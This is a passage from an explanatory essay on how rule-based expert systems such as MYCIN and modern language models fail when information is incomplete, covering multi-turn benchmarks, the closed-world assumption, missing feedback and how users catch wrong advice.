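In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 language models. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task, and broke each into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The model first receives only the question of how long it will be before he is ready. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it receives the message about melting will give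 three hours, but the right answer is five.

A second language model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message and choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The model under test could ask questions, but nobody told it that the information would arrive in pieces. The conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so it could make several attempts. For comparison, the researchers also gave the same models each original instruction whole and, separately, all of its pieces listed in a single message. They ran every version ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

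Scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces came one at a time. With all the pieces in one list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. These are the average scores, out of 100, of three of the stronger models on two of the tasks:

| Model | Task | Whole instruction | Pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
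| GPT-4.1 | Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Database queries | 93.9 | 81.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Arithmetic | 85.4 | 87.2 | 70.0 |

The models' best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models answering too early. The models made assumptions about the missing details, produced a full solution, and then stuck to it when the real details arrived.

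MYCIN reached the same result regardless of the order in which it received evidence, and the pump program dropped its blown-fuse diagnosis as soon as the technician reported that the fuse was intact. Neither would have kept the three-hour answer. These rule-based programs failed when they were never given a relevant condition, whereas Laban and colleagues gave every model the full information by the end.

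Further training may also fix the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced it on arithmetic problems, with losses of at least 31%, and then recovered between 75% and 100% of the gap by training the models further. But the problem has not disappeared in newer models. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, found that accuracy fell by up to about 30% for some models when users revised their requests during the conversation. Handling revised requests is harder than handling missing details supplied later, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

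An experiment closer to the start-button case never supplies the missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks. Each model was run in four different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its use of them. Every task had one complete version and six others, each with the goal, the background information or the restrictions either ambiguous or missing. Three attempts at each combination gave a total of 20,160 runs.

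When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear background information made the models do much more processing without improving the results. Unclear restrictions lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the restrictions fell by 73 points.

These figures are a harsh measure of the models' judgement. If a model stopped with a question, nobody answered it, and the task counted as unfinished even where a question was sensible. The researchers also held the models to restrictions that some versions of the task had left out, so a model could fail even if it followed every instruction it was given. The figures still illustrate underspecification fairly well, because the technician with her meter was in the same position.

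Language models often don't ask for missing information, even when they can. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), five models received partial or contradictory descriptions of a task and had a way to request the missing requirement. They asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 attempts. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found large differences between models on office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Not asking isn't always a fault, since some gaps are harmless and a model that asked about every one would be tiresome to use.

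In the *AM-Bench* tasks too, more questions would have solved only part of the problem. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the models' requests could have rescued much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most violations of the restrictions. This is probably because a model can easily notice a missing goal, since it has nothing to aim at, but a task with a missing restriction still looks complete, as does the question "What is the voltage at the motor's terminals?"

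## What goes wrong when the knowledge base is taken to be complete?

Builders can reword an underspecified rule once somebody notices the omission. But a knowledge base may have no rule for the fault the user is facing. The program then applies the rules it has and picks a cause from its list, even when the real cause isn't on it. Logicians had described a similar assumption of completeness in databases by the late 1970s and worked out when it was safe.

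### When can a missing fact count as false?

A traveller who finds no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in an airline's database concludes that there isn't one, even though the database contains no statement that the flight doesn't exist. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption, under which any fact that is not in the database and does not follow from it is assumed false. Under the open-world assumption, the fact would be unknown.

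Reiter's example has four teachers, three students and four facts about who teaches whom. Ordinary logic can't be used to infer who does not teach student B, because the database contains no negative facts. Someone would first have to enter the eight pairs in which the teacher does not teach the student. The closed-world assumption makes this unnecessary. It saves an airline far more work, since the airline has no direct flight between most pairs of cities.

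*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a matching procedure for programs, in which the program tries every possible way of proving a statement and, if they all fail, concludes that the statement is false. The paper shows that these conclusions follow logically if one reads the database in a "completed" form, as a set of full definitions. For the pump, the database might contain two rules: the terminals have no voltage if the fuse has blown, and they have no voltage if the cable is broken. Both rules are true, and they allow other causes. In the completed form, the terminals have no voltage *if and only if* the fuse has blown or the cable is broken, which excludes every other cause.

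Reiter stated that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and he thought that most applications met this condition. An airline timetable meets it because the airline decides which flights exist and lists them all. Nobody decides which faults a pump can have, so a list of faults contains only those that somebody has seen or thought of.

The strict closed-world assumption would not even work for diagnosis. Suppose a program has established that either the fuse has blown or the cable is broken, but not which. It can't prove that the fuse has blown, so it concludes that the fuse is intact. By the same reasoning it concludes that the cable is intact, and together these conclusions contradict what it had established. Reiter gave this example in abstract form and proved that the contradiction can't arise in databases without such either-or statements.

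A diagnostic program has to keep several possibilities open, but it can still treat its list of them as complete. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls the assumption that only the things named in the database exist domain closure, and separates it from the closed-world assumption.

Programs could depend on such assumptions without anyone having written them down. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) points out that many language-understanding systems built them into their code. Given a classification of animals, for example, a program would conclude that Fido the dog is not a reptile because it found no chain of links from "dog" up to "reptile", even though nobody had entered the fact that dogs aren't reptiles. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986) makes the related complaint that the knowledge bases of MYCIN and similar programs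 often did not specify the limits of their knowledge.

MYCIN drew no conclusion from an answer of UNKNOWN, so it did not treat missing facts as false. But it could only identify organisms in its knowledge base. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of Legionnaires' disease, whose bacterium was not understood until after MYCIN was finished. According to his paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), MYCIN answered the name of any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". A physician would get that warning only if they already suspected the new disease and typed the name of its bacterium.

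In the pump example, R2 contains the assumption. The inference from "the fuse is whole" to "the cable is broken" is reasonable only if nothing else could have interrupted the supply.

### A cause that no rule mentions

Suppose the supply also passes through a thermal cut-out, a switch that opens when the motor gets too hot. None of the three rules mentions it. Of every 100 pumps with zero voltage at the terminals, 60 have a blown fuse, 25 have a broken cable and 15 have a tripped cut-out. (These numbers are invented, and each pump has only one fault.)

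The program's confidence could be compared with these figures if it calculated percentages from repair records instead of using certainty factors. Its records would cover only the two causes on its list, which account for 85 of the 100 pumps, so it would give the fuse 60/85, or 71%, when the true figure is 60%.

The technician now removes the fuse and finds it intact. That leaves 40 pumps, 25 with a broken cable and 15 with a tripped cut-out, so the cable is the cause in 25/40, or 62.5%, of them. The program has only the broken cable left as a possible cause, so it gives it a probability of 100%. If she then tests the cable and finds it intact too, the program has no other cause to propose.

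| What the technician has found | Pumps that fit | Program's diagnosis | Program's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal voltage is zero | 100 | Blown fuse | 71% | 60% |
| Fuse is whole | 40 | Broken cable | 100% | 62.5% |
| Cable is sound | 15 | None | – | – |

The error grows as the session goes on. At first the list covers 85% of the pumps, and the program overstates the probability that the fuse is at fault by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.2. Once the fuse is ruled out, the list covers only 62.5% of the remaining pumps, and the program overstates the probability of each remaining listed fault by a factor of 1.6. This happens even though the technician's answers are all correct, because each answer removes pumps with listed faults and leaves the ones with tripped cut-outs.

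The program therefore reports its highest confidence where it is least reliable. Its list contains the right cause for 85 of the 100 pumps. But of the 40 pumps that get as far as the cable, 15 have a good cable, and a technician who trusts the 100% will replace it.

### Why don't certainty factors show the gap?

The original pump program would report the broken cable at 0.7, which looks more modest than 100%. The specialist chose that factor without considering the cut-out, and no one set aside the remaining 0.3 for unlisted causes, though a user might suppose otherwise.

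In this example, 0.7 happens to be close to the true figure of 62.5%. At a hotter site, where the cut-out trips three times as often as the cable breaks, the true figure would be 25%, but the program would still print 0.7.

More evidence can make the problem worse. Suppose a second rule concludes from damp ground that the cable is broken, with a factor of 0.5. The program combines the two factors as 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The apparent allowance for other causes has halved from 0.3 to 0.15, although damp ground is no evidence that the cut-out is closed. The program has no factor for the cut-out that evidence could raise or lower. If it showed one, even at zero, the technician would know that the program could represent that cause.

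Replacing certainty factors with probabilities would not by itself solve this. In the late 1980s, Wellman and Heckerman's *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning* reviewed methods for making decisions with incomplete models. The methods all dealt with missing numbers, but none could handle events missing from the model. A designer could add an entry for "some other cause" and give it 15%, which would correct every figure in the table. But to find the 15%, somebody would have to keep records of the breakdowns whose causes were not on the list.

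Wellman and Heckerman also show that a probability can be wrong for cases unlike those it was based on. They discuss a model of patients with too much calcium in the blood, based on a program called NESTOR, in which the probability of coma is 5% before any other evidence. That is far too high for people in general, though it may be right for patients whose doctors have sent them for calcium tests. The knowledge base doesn't define which population it applies to, so a builder who wanted to extend it to other disorders could not tell which figures would still hold.

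### Two faults at once

The calculation assumed that every pump had exactly one fault. The pump program makes the same assumption, because R2 requires an intact fuse. When the technician finds a blown fuse, R2 does not apply and the program never suggests the cable.

However, a damaged cable can blow a fuse. If the cable's insulation has worn through, a short circuit can form, and the current rises sharply and melts the wire in the fuse. The program correctly reports a blown fuse, the technician fits a new one, and it blows as well. The program's list includes both faults but not the combination of the two.

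Builders had a reason to ignore combinations of faults. If two faults are independent and each affects one pump in 100, only one pump in 10,000 has both. But here one fault causes the other, so the two occur together more often than that calculation suggests.

Builders also can't simply list the combinations, because there are too many. Three faults can occur in seven combinations, counting each fault alone, but 20 faults can occur in more than a million. Even if a builder considered only pairs, 20 faults would give 190 to discuss with the specialist. MYCIN had an easier task in one respect, because a single drug could cover several possible organisms and the program didn't have to settle on one, whereas no single spare part repairs both a fuse and a cable.

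### Why can't builders list every exception?

With the cut-out added, R2 would conclude that the cable is broken if the voltage is zero, the fuse is whole and the cut-out has not tripped. It would still be wrong if someone had switched off the supply at the main board, or if a wire inside the meter's probe had snapped. A useful rule about the everyday world has exceptions that nobody can list in full, which McCarthy called the qualification problem.

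Douglas Lenat, who led a project called Cyc to give computers everyday knowledge, described how builders ran into this problem. His talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* uses the example of a simple diagnostic rule: if the doctor asks whether the patient has some condition and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. The rule works well for headaches but may fail for a question about insanity in the family, because patients sometimes lie about such things. After a wrong diagnosis, the builder adds an "unless" clause to cover lying, and later another for the next failure.

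Lenat points out that the clause about lying has nothing to do with medicine, which is one reason it was missing. He reports that his program EURISKO, given definitions of the terms in the rule, could work out about half a dozen ways the rule could fail. The patient might have lied, or the doctor might have misunderstood the answer. As the program moved to more general concepts, it found less plausible but still possible reasons, such as that the doctor was not really a doctor or that only one person had been in the room.

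Even a complete list of exceptions would create a new difficulty. Reiter's example is the rule that birds fly, except for penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. Suppose the rule names every exception and all anyone knows about Tweety is that she is a bird. To conclude that she flies, a program must prove that she isn't a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception on the list. It can't prove any of these, so it draws no conclusion. A pump program built this way would have to ask the technician about the main board, the meter's probe and dozens of other things before it could identify the cable as the cause.

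The alternative is to assume that no exception applies unless there is information to the contrary. Reiter calls this default reasoning, and people depend on it too. An experienced technician doesn't rule out a broken probe before she looks at the fuse. Builders therefore could not have avoided the completeness assumption altogether. But the technician can drop the assumption when a new cable makes no difference, whereas the pump program has no other cause to consider.

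### Why did builders think they had covered enough?

Specialists leave things out without knowing it. In Lenat's account, a specialist explains how he solves a problem, the builder programs that method, and the program fails. The specialist then remembers "one thing I forgot to tell you", and after the next failure he remembers another. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, count missing "obvious" facts among the reasons expert systems failed on unusual cases. Most people know these facts, such as that someone who dies stays dead, but builders never captured them in their interviews with experts.

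Course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, *Interaction with Expert*, describe a medical program that made this kind of mistake. The patient was a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headache, lethargy and heart symptoms. The program ranked lung cancer first, with a score of 0.81, but she had endocarditis, an infection of the heart. The physician agreed that lung cancer fitted the symptoms but said he would never expect it in someone so young. The builders then added rules to exclude certain cancers in young patients.

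The notes use the case to argue that experts can't tell all they know but quickly spot errors. This is a fair defence of the builders' method, since one test case led to a rule that the interviews had missed. But the method worked because the builders happened to try a teenager. If every test patient had been over 50, lung cancer would have remained a possible diagnosis for a child.

Test cases are likely to miss the same things as the rules when both come from the same specialist. Suppose he repairs pumps at a factory where the operators reset tripped cut-outs themselves and call him only when that doesn't help. He has repaired hundreds of dead pumps without ever finding a tripped cut-out. The builders take their rules from his memory and their test cases from his records. The program then gets every test case right but fails on 15 of every 100 pumps at a factory where nobody resets the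 cut-outs.

With cases from many factories, the builders would soon find a cause that common, but not the rare ones. If a cause accounts for one breakdown in 200, a random set of 100 test cases has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of containing no example of it. Twenty such causes would account for a tenth of all breakdowns, and on average the tests would miss 12 of them. The builders could fix every error they found and still not know about more than half of the rare causes.

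### Did MYCIN find meningitis in a bicycle?

Some bad advice comes from using a program far outside its field. Lenat says in his talk that MYCIN is better than most experts at deciding which of five kinds of meningitis a patient has, but that if you ask it for help with a broken bicycle, it will diagnose the bicycle with one of the five.

Lenat describes no session in which this happened, and he almost certainly imagined it. MYCIN asked the questions, on matters such as the patient's age, sex and laboratory results, so a user could not have told it about a bicycle. At most, the user could have pretended that the bicycle was a patient and made up the answers. The talk is undated, but it refers to his group's article on Cyc as already published. That article, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), explains brittleness by quoting McCarthy, who had been collecting examples of his own.

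McCarthy's examples are more likely to be real. His notes of April 1983, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, describe a bug in the previous month's version of MYCIN. The program accepted amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, as a possible site of infection even when the user had identified the patient as male. McCarthy writes that the program "turns out" to have this bug, and the same notes contain login details for a guest account, so he had probably tried the program himself.

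He considered the bug irrelevant to the program's real use, since the physician would know better, but he was more interested in how it had to be fixed. A person needs only to be told that amniotic fluid occurs only in pregnant females, whereas correcting MYCIN required somebody who understood the program to read part of it, change several rules and add another.

A second example is cholera, a gut infection that kills by draining the body of fluid. According to McCarthy's 1984 lecture, if a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course was finished. McCarthy's draft of July 1983 uses cholera as an example of two simultaneous processes, the drug killing the bacteria while the patient loses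 fluid, but doesn't mention MYCIN's advice. The detail of two weeks in the lecture suggests that McCarthy had tried the case by then. He probably observed this recommendation, but he printed no transcript to confirm it.

The cholera case is the more useful of the two because the advice was sound within the limits of MYCIN's knowledge base. McCarthy lists bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments as the things MYCIN had information about. The list does not include illness or death, so by MYCIN's criteria the treatment only had to kill the bacteria.

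McCarthy expected any physician to know that the fluid loss needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. Users are safer when the advice is more absurd, because they can more easily see that something is wrong. The technician whose pump stopped because of a tripped cut-out has no such warning, because a broken cable is a reasonable diagnosis for a dead pump.

### Do language models decline questions they can't answer?

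A language model has no fixed list of diagnoses, and it can reply "I don't know." *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models do so when they should. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

The researchers combined 20 sets of questions, more than 35,000 questions in all, and gave them to 20 models. Some questions lacked essential information, and others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. For three of the sets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They also included answerable questions to catch models that declined to answer too often.

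Under a generous definition, a reply counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out what was missing or answered only part of the question. A smaller language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

The main score was recall, which is how often a model abstained on questions that called for it. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 did best on average, but no model led on every set. Size made almost no difference among versions of Llama with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

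Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but the researchers also followed another model through its stages of training and found that abstention fell during the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

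This may have a cause similar to the gap in the pump's test cases. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with a clear answer, because a computer can score the results. If every problem has an answer, a model never earns a reward for replying that there isn't one.

The models in the test, which also included o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old, so their scores are not a reliable way to predict how current models would do. Even then, carefully written standing instructions made models abstain more often, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that this fixed the underlying problem.

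*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to use it to decline unsolvable problems. This gives some reason to think that training could do better. The pump program has no comparable information about the cut-out, so no change to its instructions could elicit it.

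## Why could the system not tell that its advice was failing?

The worn cable melted the new fuse as soon as the supply came on, which usually means a short circuit. The technician goes back to the terminal to report this, but the session has ended, so she starts another. At the program's prompts, she enters that the motor doesn't turn, the terminal voltage is zero and the fuse is blown. She gave the same answers an hour ago, so the program prints the same diagnosis, a blown fuse at 0.8, and she will melt a third fuse if she follows it.

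None of the three rules has a condition about what anyone has already tried, so no question gives her a chance to mention it.

A colleague who stayed with the job would look at the pump, suggest a repair, wait while she carried it out, and look again to see whether it had worked. Coupling is the two-way link through which a system gets this kind of evidence from its surroundings, including the effects of its own advice. The pump program received only the answers to its own questions, and it received nothing after it printed its advice.

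The technician can still tell that the advice failed, because she can see that the motor is dead. That may be enough for an experienced technician. But this one consulted the program because she wasn't sure what was wrong, and it stops being useful to her just when the job turns out to be difficult.

### Could the builders have added the question?

A builder could easily fix this case by adding a rule that if a new fuse blows at once, the cable has a short circuit. A general question such as "Did that work?" is harder to use, because "no" can mean several things. Suppose the technician replaces the cable and the motor still doesn't turn. The old cable may have been sound, or it may have been one of two faults, or she may have connected the new one badly. To interpret her "no", the program would need a record of what it had advised, rules about what should happen after each repair, and a way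 to check that she had done the repair properly.

MYCIN could not compare a patient's present condition with what its earlier advice should have achieved, because it did not keep its results from one consultation to the next. Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1980), in *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making*, explain that its builders designed it to choose a treatment at one critical moment in a patient's hospital stay. The builders later added a way to restart it, so that a physician could update the facts that might have changed and get a new consultation, but the program lost the results of the first one.

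MYCIN took earlier treatment into account where a rule required it. For example, it handled meningitis differently in patients who had already received an antibiotic, even though their laboratory results might look the same as those of untreated patients. The physician could therefore report that a patient had been given a drug, but the restarted program had no record that it had recommended the drug.

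### The person as an interface

In *Cognitive Technologies* (*AI Magazine*, 1985), Woods traced the problem to designers' focus on building a machine that would usually produce the right answer. Such a machine still needed somebody to collect its data and carry out its decisions, and designers typically left both jobs to the user instead of automating them. In his words, the task became how to "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

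As a result, once the user had started the session, the program determined which facts to collect and when it had enough. The user's part came at the end, when she could accept or reject the answer.

Woods described a hypothetical program and left readers to judge how closely it resembled real ones, though he added that people had built expert systems this way. MYCIN fits the description fairly well. The physician could type WHY or UNKNOWN, and the program asked some basic questions early to suit him, but the rules determined most of what he could tell it.

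Woods argues that machine control does harm, citing studies of video display work, a steel mill and other computer-mediated jobs. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about diagnostic advice.

He also draws on a closer comparison, Alty and Coombs's study of university computer users seeking help from human advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser kept control, asking for particular facts, thinking about them, and offering a solution with little explanation of how he had reached it. This usually solved some problem, but often only a narrow version of the user's real problem. In the more successful meetings, an experienced user and a specialist in the local computer system shared control and worked out together which facts mattered.

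No machine gave advice in these meetings, which suggests that an adviser's control can cause trouble by itself. But the users in the successful meetings were experienced, and their knowledge may explain both why they took more control and why they got better help. The comparison therefore can't show that a beginner would do better if the program let her lead.

Some designers saw that users wanted to volunteer information. Woods quotes a proposal by Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber that a medical program should let physicians enter facts they considered important, "even if they are not used internally". He presents this as an attempt to make physicians more willing to accept the machine's answer. A physician who reported an unusual rash could reasonably have assumed that the program had used it in the diagnosis.

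Woods thought that designers were treating reluctant users as the problem, when the reluctance was very often a symptom of poor coupling.

### What did the questions leave out?

Backward chaining made the loss worse because the engine requests only the facts its rules require. Fagan and colleagues count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of questions, and a busy physician would probably have agreed. But it also excludes any information that no rule mentions.

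Suppose the technician notices scorched insulation on the cable while measuring the voltage. This is her best clue, and a colleague would want to hear about it, but the program has no question about scorching or about what she suspects.

The program also doesn't register changes during the session. If a loose connection restores the voltage a minute later, the program keeps her answer of "zero", just as it would have kept the reactor operator's early answer about the water level.

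Typing mistakes get through in the same way. A program can reject an answer it doesn't recognise, but if it asks about a fuse and the user types "yes" when she means "no", the answer is valid and the program has no other evidence about the fuse to compare it with.

Asking the user for facts had advantages. A program that asks questions can be used on any pump without anyone installing equipment. MYCIN also needed some facts that no instrument could have supplied, such as a physician's judgement of how the bacteria had probably entered the body. Woods's criticism is strongest where a machine could have measured the missing facts or the user was ready to volunteer them.

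### A copier with a few sensors

The help program on Xerox's copier could detect only some of what its users did. It registered when they opened or closed certain parts, and used those changes to choose the next instruction. Suchman recorded pairs of inexperienced users working with it. In *Plans and Situated Actions* she sets out what happened in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what it displayed, and the designer's reason for displaying it.

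One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The program told them to close the document cover, but they closed the whole attachment for bound documents instead. The program detected this and went back to its previous instruction, to open the attachment. The pair read the instruction out one step at a time, and after each step one of them said "We did that". The program could not detect speech, and its sensors showed only that the attachment was closed.

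The users pressed "Help" to find out why they were stuck in a loop. The designer had assumed that anyone pressing it at that point would want the current screen explained, so the system explained the screen. In another recording, two users got out of the same loop by looking at the machine again and finding the real document cover.

Another pair had finished the whole job but found the pages in the wrong order. The program had no access to the marks on the paper, so it could not detect the fault. The pair had already made the loose master copy needed for copying a bound document, and now only needed to copy from that. But when they tried again, they described the job as they had before, as copying from a bound document. The program started from the beginning and gave instructions for preparing the machine for a bound document.

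The users waited for the system to move on. When it didn't, one of them suggested lifting the attachment and putting it down again: "Maybe it'll think we're done." They could not report what they had done, so they tried to produce false evidence for the sensors, which shows how poor the coupling was. The trick failed because they moved the wrong part. According to Suchman, opening and closing the document cover would have worked. They eventually solved the problem by describing the document as unbound instead.

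These recordings show that adding sensors helps only with what those sensors detect. The program could detect a closed cover, but the users' problem lay in what had happened earlier and in how the copies had turned out. Suchman observes that the program had no record of those earlier events and no access to the users' reports about the copies. The recordings can't show how often such trouble occurred, and Suchman also describes occasions when the display gave users just what they needed.

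### What happened when sensors replaced the questions?

A program that received many measurements is a better test of the argument. The Ventilator Manager, or VM, was a Stanford research program that grew out of MYCIN. It gave advice about patients who needed a mechanical ventilator to breathe after heart surgery. According to *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task*, by Fagan, Kunz and colleagues, VM received more than 30 measurements from the intensive care unit at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco every two or ten minutes, including heart rate, blood pressure and the gases in the patient's breath. That came to about 5,000 readings a day for each patient.

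The builders wanted VM not to interrupt staff with questions, so it worked forward from the readings it had. Each time a new set arrived, it discarded readings that its rules classed as spurious, identified the patient's current type of breathing support, and adjusted its expected ranges. Then it assessed the patient's condition and compared the treatment with its longer-term goals.

VM could therefore use changes over time. One of its rules required, among other things, that the patient's pulse had not changed by 20 beats a minute within the last 15 minutes. Its readings also expired, unlike the technician's "zero". VM relied on a breathing rate for 15 minutes and then treated it as unknown.

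The sensors also made some rules less ambiguous. Many of VM's rules required a reading to be "acceptable", and other rules defined what was acceptable at each stage of treatment. For example, the upper limit for carbon dioxide in the breath rose when a patient came off the ventilator. The pump program had no such definitions, so it could not distinguish a voltage measured with the start button held down from one measured with it released.

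An excerpt from VM's output shows the loop working. The T-piece it mentions supplies oxygen through a tube while the patient breathes unaided.

| Time | VM's output |
|---|---|
| 16:40 | Consider putting the patient on the T-piece, if the blood oxygen and heart trace are satisfactory and the patient is awake |
| 18:00 | The patient is getting too much ventilation; reduce it |
| 18:10 | The program assumes that the patient is starting on the T-piece |
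| 18:17 | The patient is getting too little ventilation |
| 18:22 | The patient is still getting too little ventilation |

VM inferred the change of treatment by itself and detected a problem within seven minutes. The output doesn't show whether the staff were following the 16:40 suggestion or had made their own decision. In either case, VM could reason about what they had actually done.

### What did the sensors leave unsolved?

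VM had no measurement of whether the patient was awake, so it made its advice conditional on the patient being awake and left the staff to check. This saved them from answering the program's questions, but the result never reached the program. Fagan and colleagues acknowledge that this gave VM a "more nebulous view of the patient's situation" unless later readings showed that somebody had acted on the suggestion.

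Some evidence also arrived too late. The laboratory took 20 to 30 minutes to analyse a blood sample, and by then the patient might be on a different kind of support. VM could not go back to the time of the sample and reconsider the readings that had come in since. A physician with the same result could use it to explain an earlier change in the patient's breathing.

The staff might also not follow VM's advice if they knew something it had no data on or used different criteria. Fagan and colleagues mention that staff delayed some T-piece trials because they were worried about disturbing the patient in the next bed. VM's readings could show that the treatment had not changed, but not why.

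Sensors don't supply missing rules either. A sensor at the pump motor's terminals would still read zero after the technician had replaced a working cable. The program would then have evidence that its diagnosis was wrong, but it would still have no rule about the cut-out. And if the sensor took a reading every two minutes, it would probably miss the moment when a new fuse blew.

VM helped its builders find such gaps by plotting every measurement that fell outside its expected range, whether or not a rule could explain it. When the same combination of these measurements kept appearing without triggering a rule about the patient's condition, the builders considered adding a rule for it. A program that asks only the questions its rules require can't reveal gaps this way, because it never collects the unexplained findings.

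Clinicians had little more opportunity to enter their suspicions into VM than the technician had with the pump program. Staff could enter extra test results, but the builders had deliberately avoided a dialogue with users. They used VM to test new methods, and in their account they explain what the sensors made possible but do not compare how patients fared with and without the program.

*An Extendable Knowledge-Based System for the Control of Mechanical Ventilation* (Dojat and Pachet, 1992) describes a later French program that read the patient's monitors and adjusted the ventilator directly. Such a program doesn't have to infer whether anyone followed its advice. But if it accepts a false reading, it can change the patient's treatment before a nurse or physician can question the reading, whereas VM's suggestions had to go through someone who could look at the patient first.

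### How soon should a program change its advice?

If a program receives the results of its advice, its builders must decide how bad those results have to be before it changes its conclusion. Fagan and colleagues noticed that clinicians didn't like to change treatments often. After moving a patient to less support, clinicians would let the patient's condition fall somewhat below the standard required for that move before reversing it.

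VM imitated this with pairs of rules. The rule for moving a patient to the T-piece required readings within the acceptable range, while the rule for ending the trial required a very high or very low reading. When the machine did all of a patient's breathing, VM's acceptable range for average blood pressure was 75 to 110, "very low" began at 60, and "very high" began at 120. If a pair of rules used those limits, a pressure of 112 would prevent a step forward without triggering a step back. With a single limit of 110, a patient whose pressure wandered between 109 and 111 could get contradictory advice every few minutes.

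The gap between the limits also has a cost, because a treatment that is slowly failing can stay inside it for some time.

People face the same choice and sometimes get it badly wrong. Woods and colleagues describe fixation, in which operators form a reasonable diagnosis from early evidence and then stick to it as contrary evidence arrives. Some operators repeat an action or recheck the same readings several times, although nothing improves. Others try one idea after another without considering the right one, or explain away every sign that something is wrong. The teams at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl seem to have done this, even though they had far more instruments than a technician with a meter.

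Feedback alone does not guarantee that anyone will revise a diagnosis. Woods and colleagues find that poor feedback often contributes to fixation on a mistaken diagnosis, so it is worth improving. But they report that it usually takes a person with a fresh point of view to get a team to abandon the diagnosis.

The pump program recommends a new fuse every time the last one blows because it receives no evidence against that advice. It keeps no record of the first session, so the second uses the same three questions and leads to the same answer. This looks like fixation from the outside, but a fixated operator has contrary evidence and discounts it.

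## How well does the user catch the system's mistakes?

The technician may be unable to report that the program's last piece of advice failed, but she can reject the next one. Designers knew their programs would sometimes be wrong, and they relied on the user, who was already gathering the data, to reject the bad answers. Woods called this filtering, and complained in 1985 that researchers knew very little about what made people good or bad at it.

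Woods points out that builders relied on specialists and engineers to catch the program's errors during development. This gave builders some reason to expect users to catch errors too, but users often lacked both the specialists' expertise in the field and the engineers' expertise in the program.

### Telling good advice from bad

Woods proposed describing the user's task with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists had developed for jobs such as spotting a faint echo on a radar screen. The theory separates the user's sensitivity, which is how well she tells good advice from bad, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she overrules the machine. Her criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for her.

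In the pump example, the program correctly diagnoses 85 of the 100 dead pumps and wrongly blames the cable for the other 15, which have a tripped cut-out. Suppose the technician has some doubt about each final diagnosis, and more on average about the wrong ones. Her doubt varies from case to case, so she doubts some correct diagnoses more than some wrong ones.

Measure her doubt in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, counting from the average doubt that good advice causes. On this scale her sensitivity, written d′, is the average doubt that bad advice causes. Her criterion, k, is the level of doubt at which she overrules the program. If both kinds of doubt follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

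share of bad advice caught = Φ(d′ − k)

share of good advice overruled = Φ(−k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives a beginner a sensitivity of 1 and an experienced technician a sensitivity of 2. A wary user overrules at a doubt of 0.5, and a trusting one only at 2. (All these values are invented.)

| User | Bad diagnoses caught, of 15 | Good diagnoses overruled, of 85 |
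|---|---|---|
| Wary beginner | 10.4 | 26.2 |
| Trusting beginner | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Wary expert | 14.0 | 26.2 |
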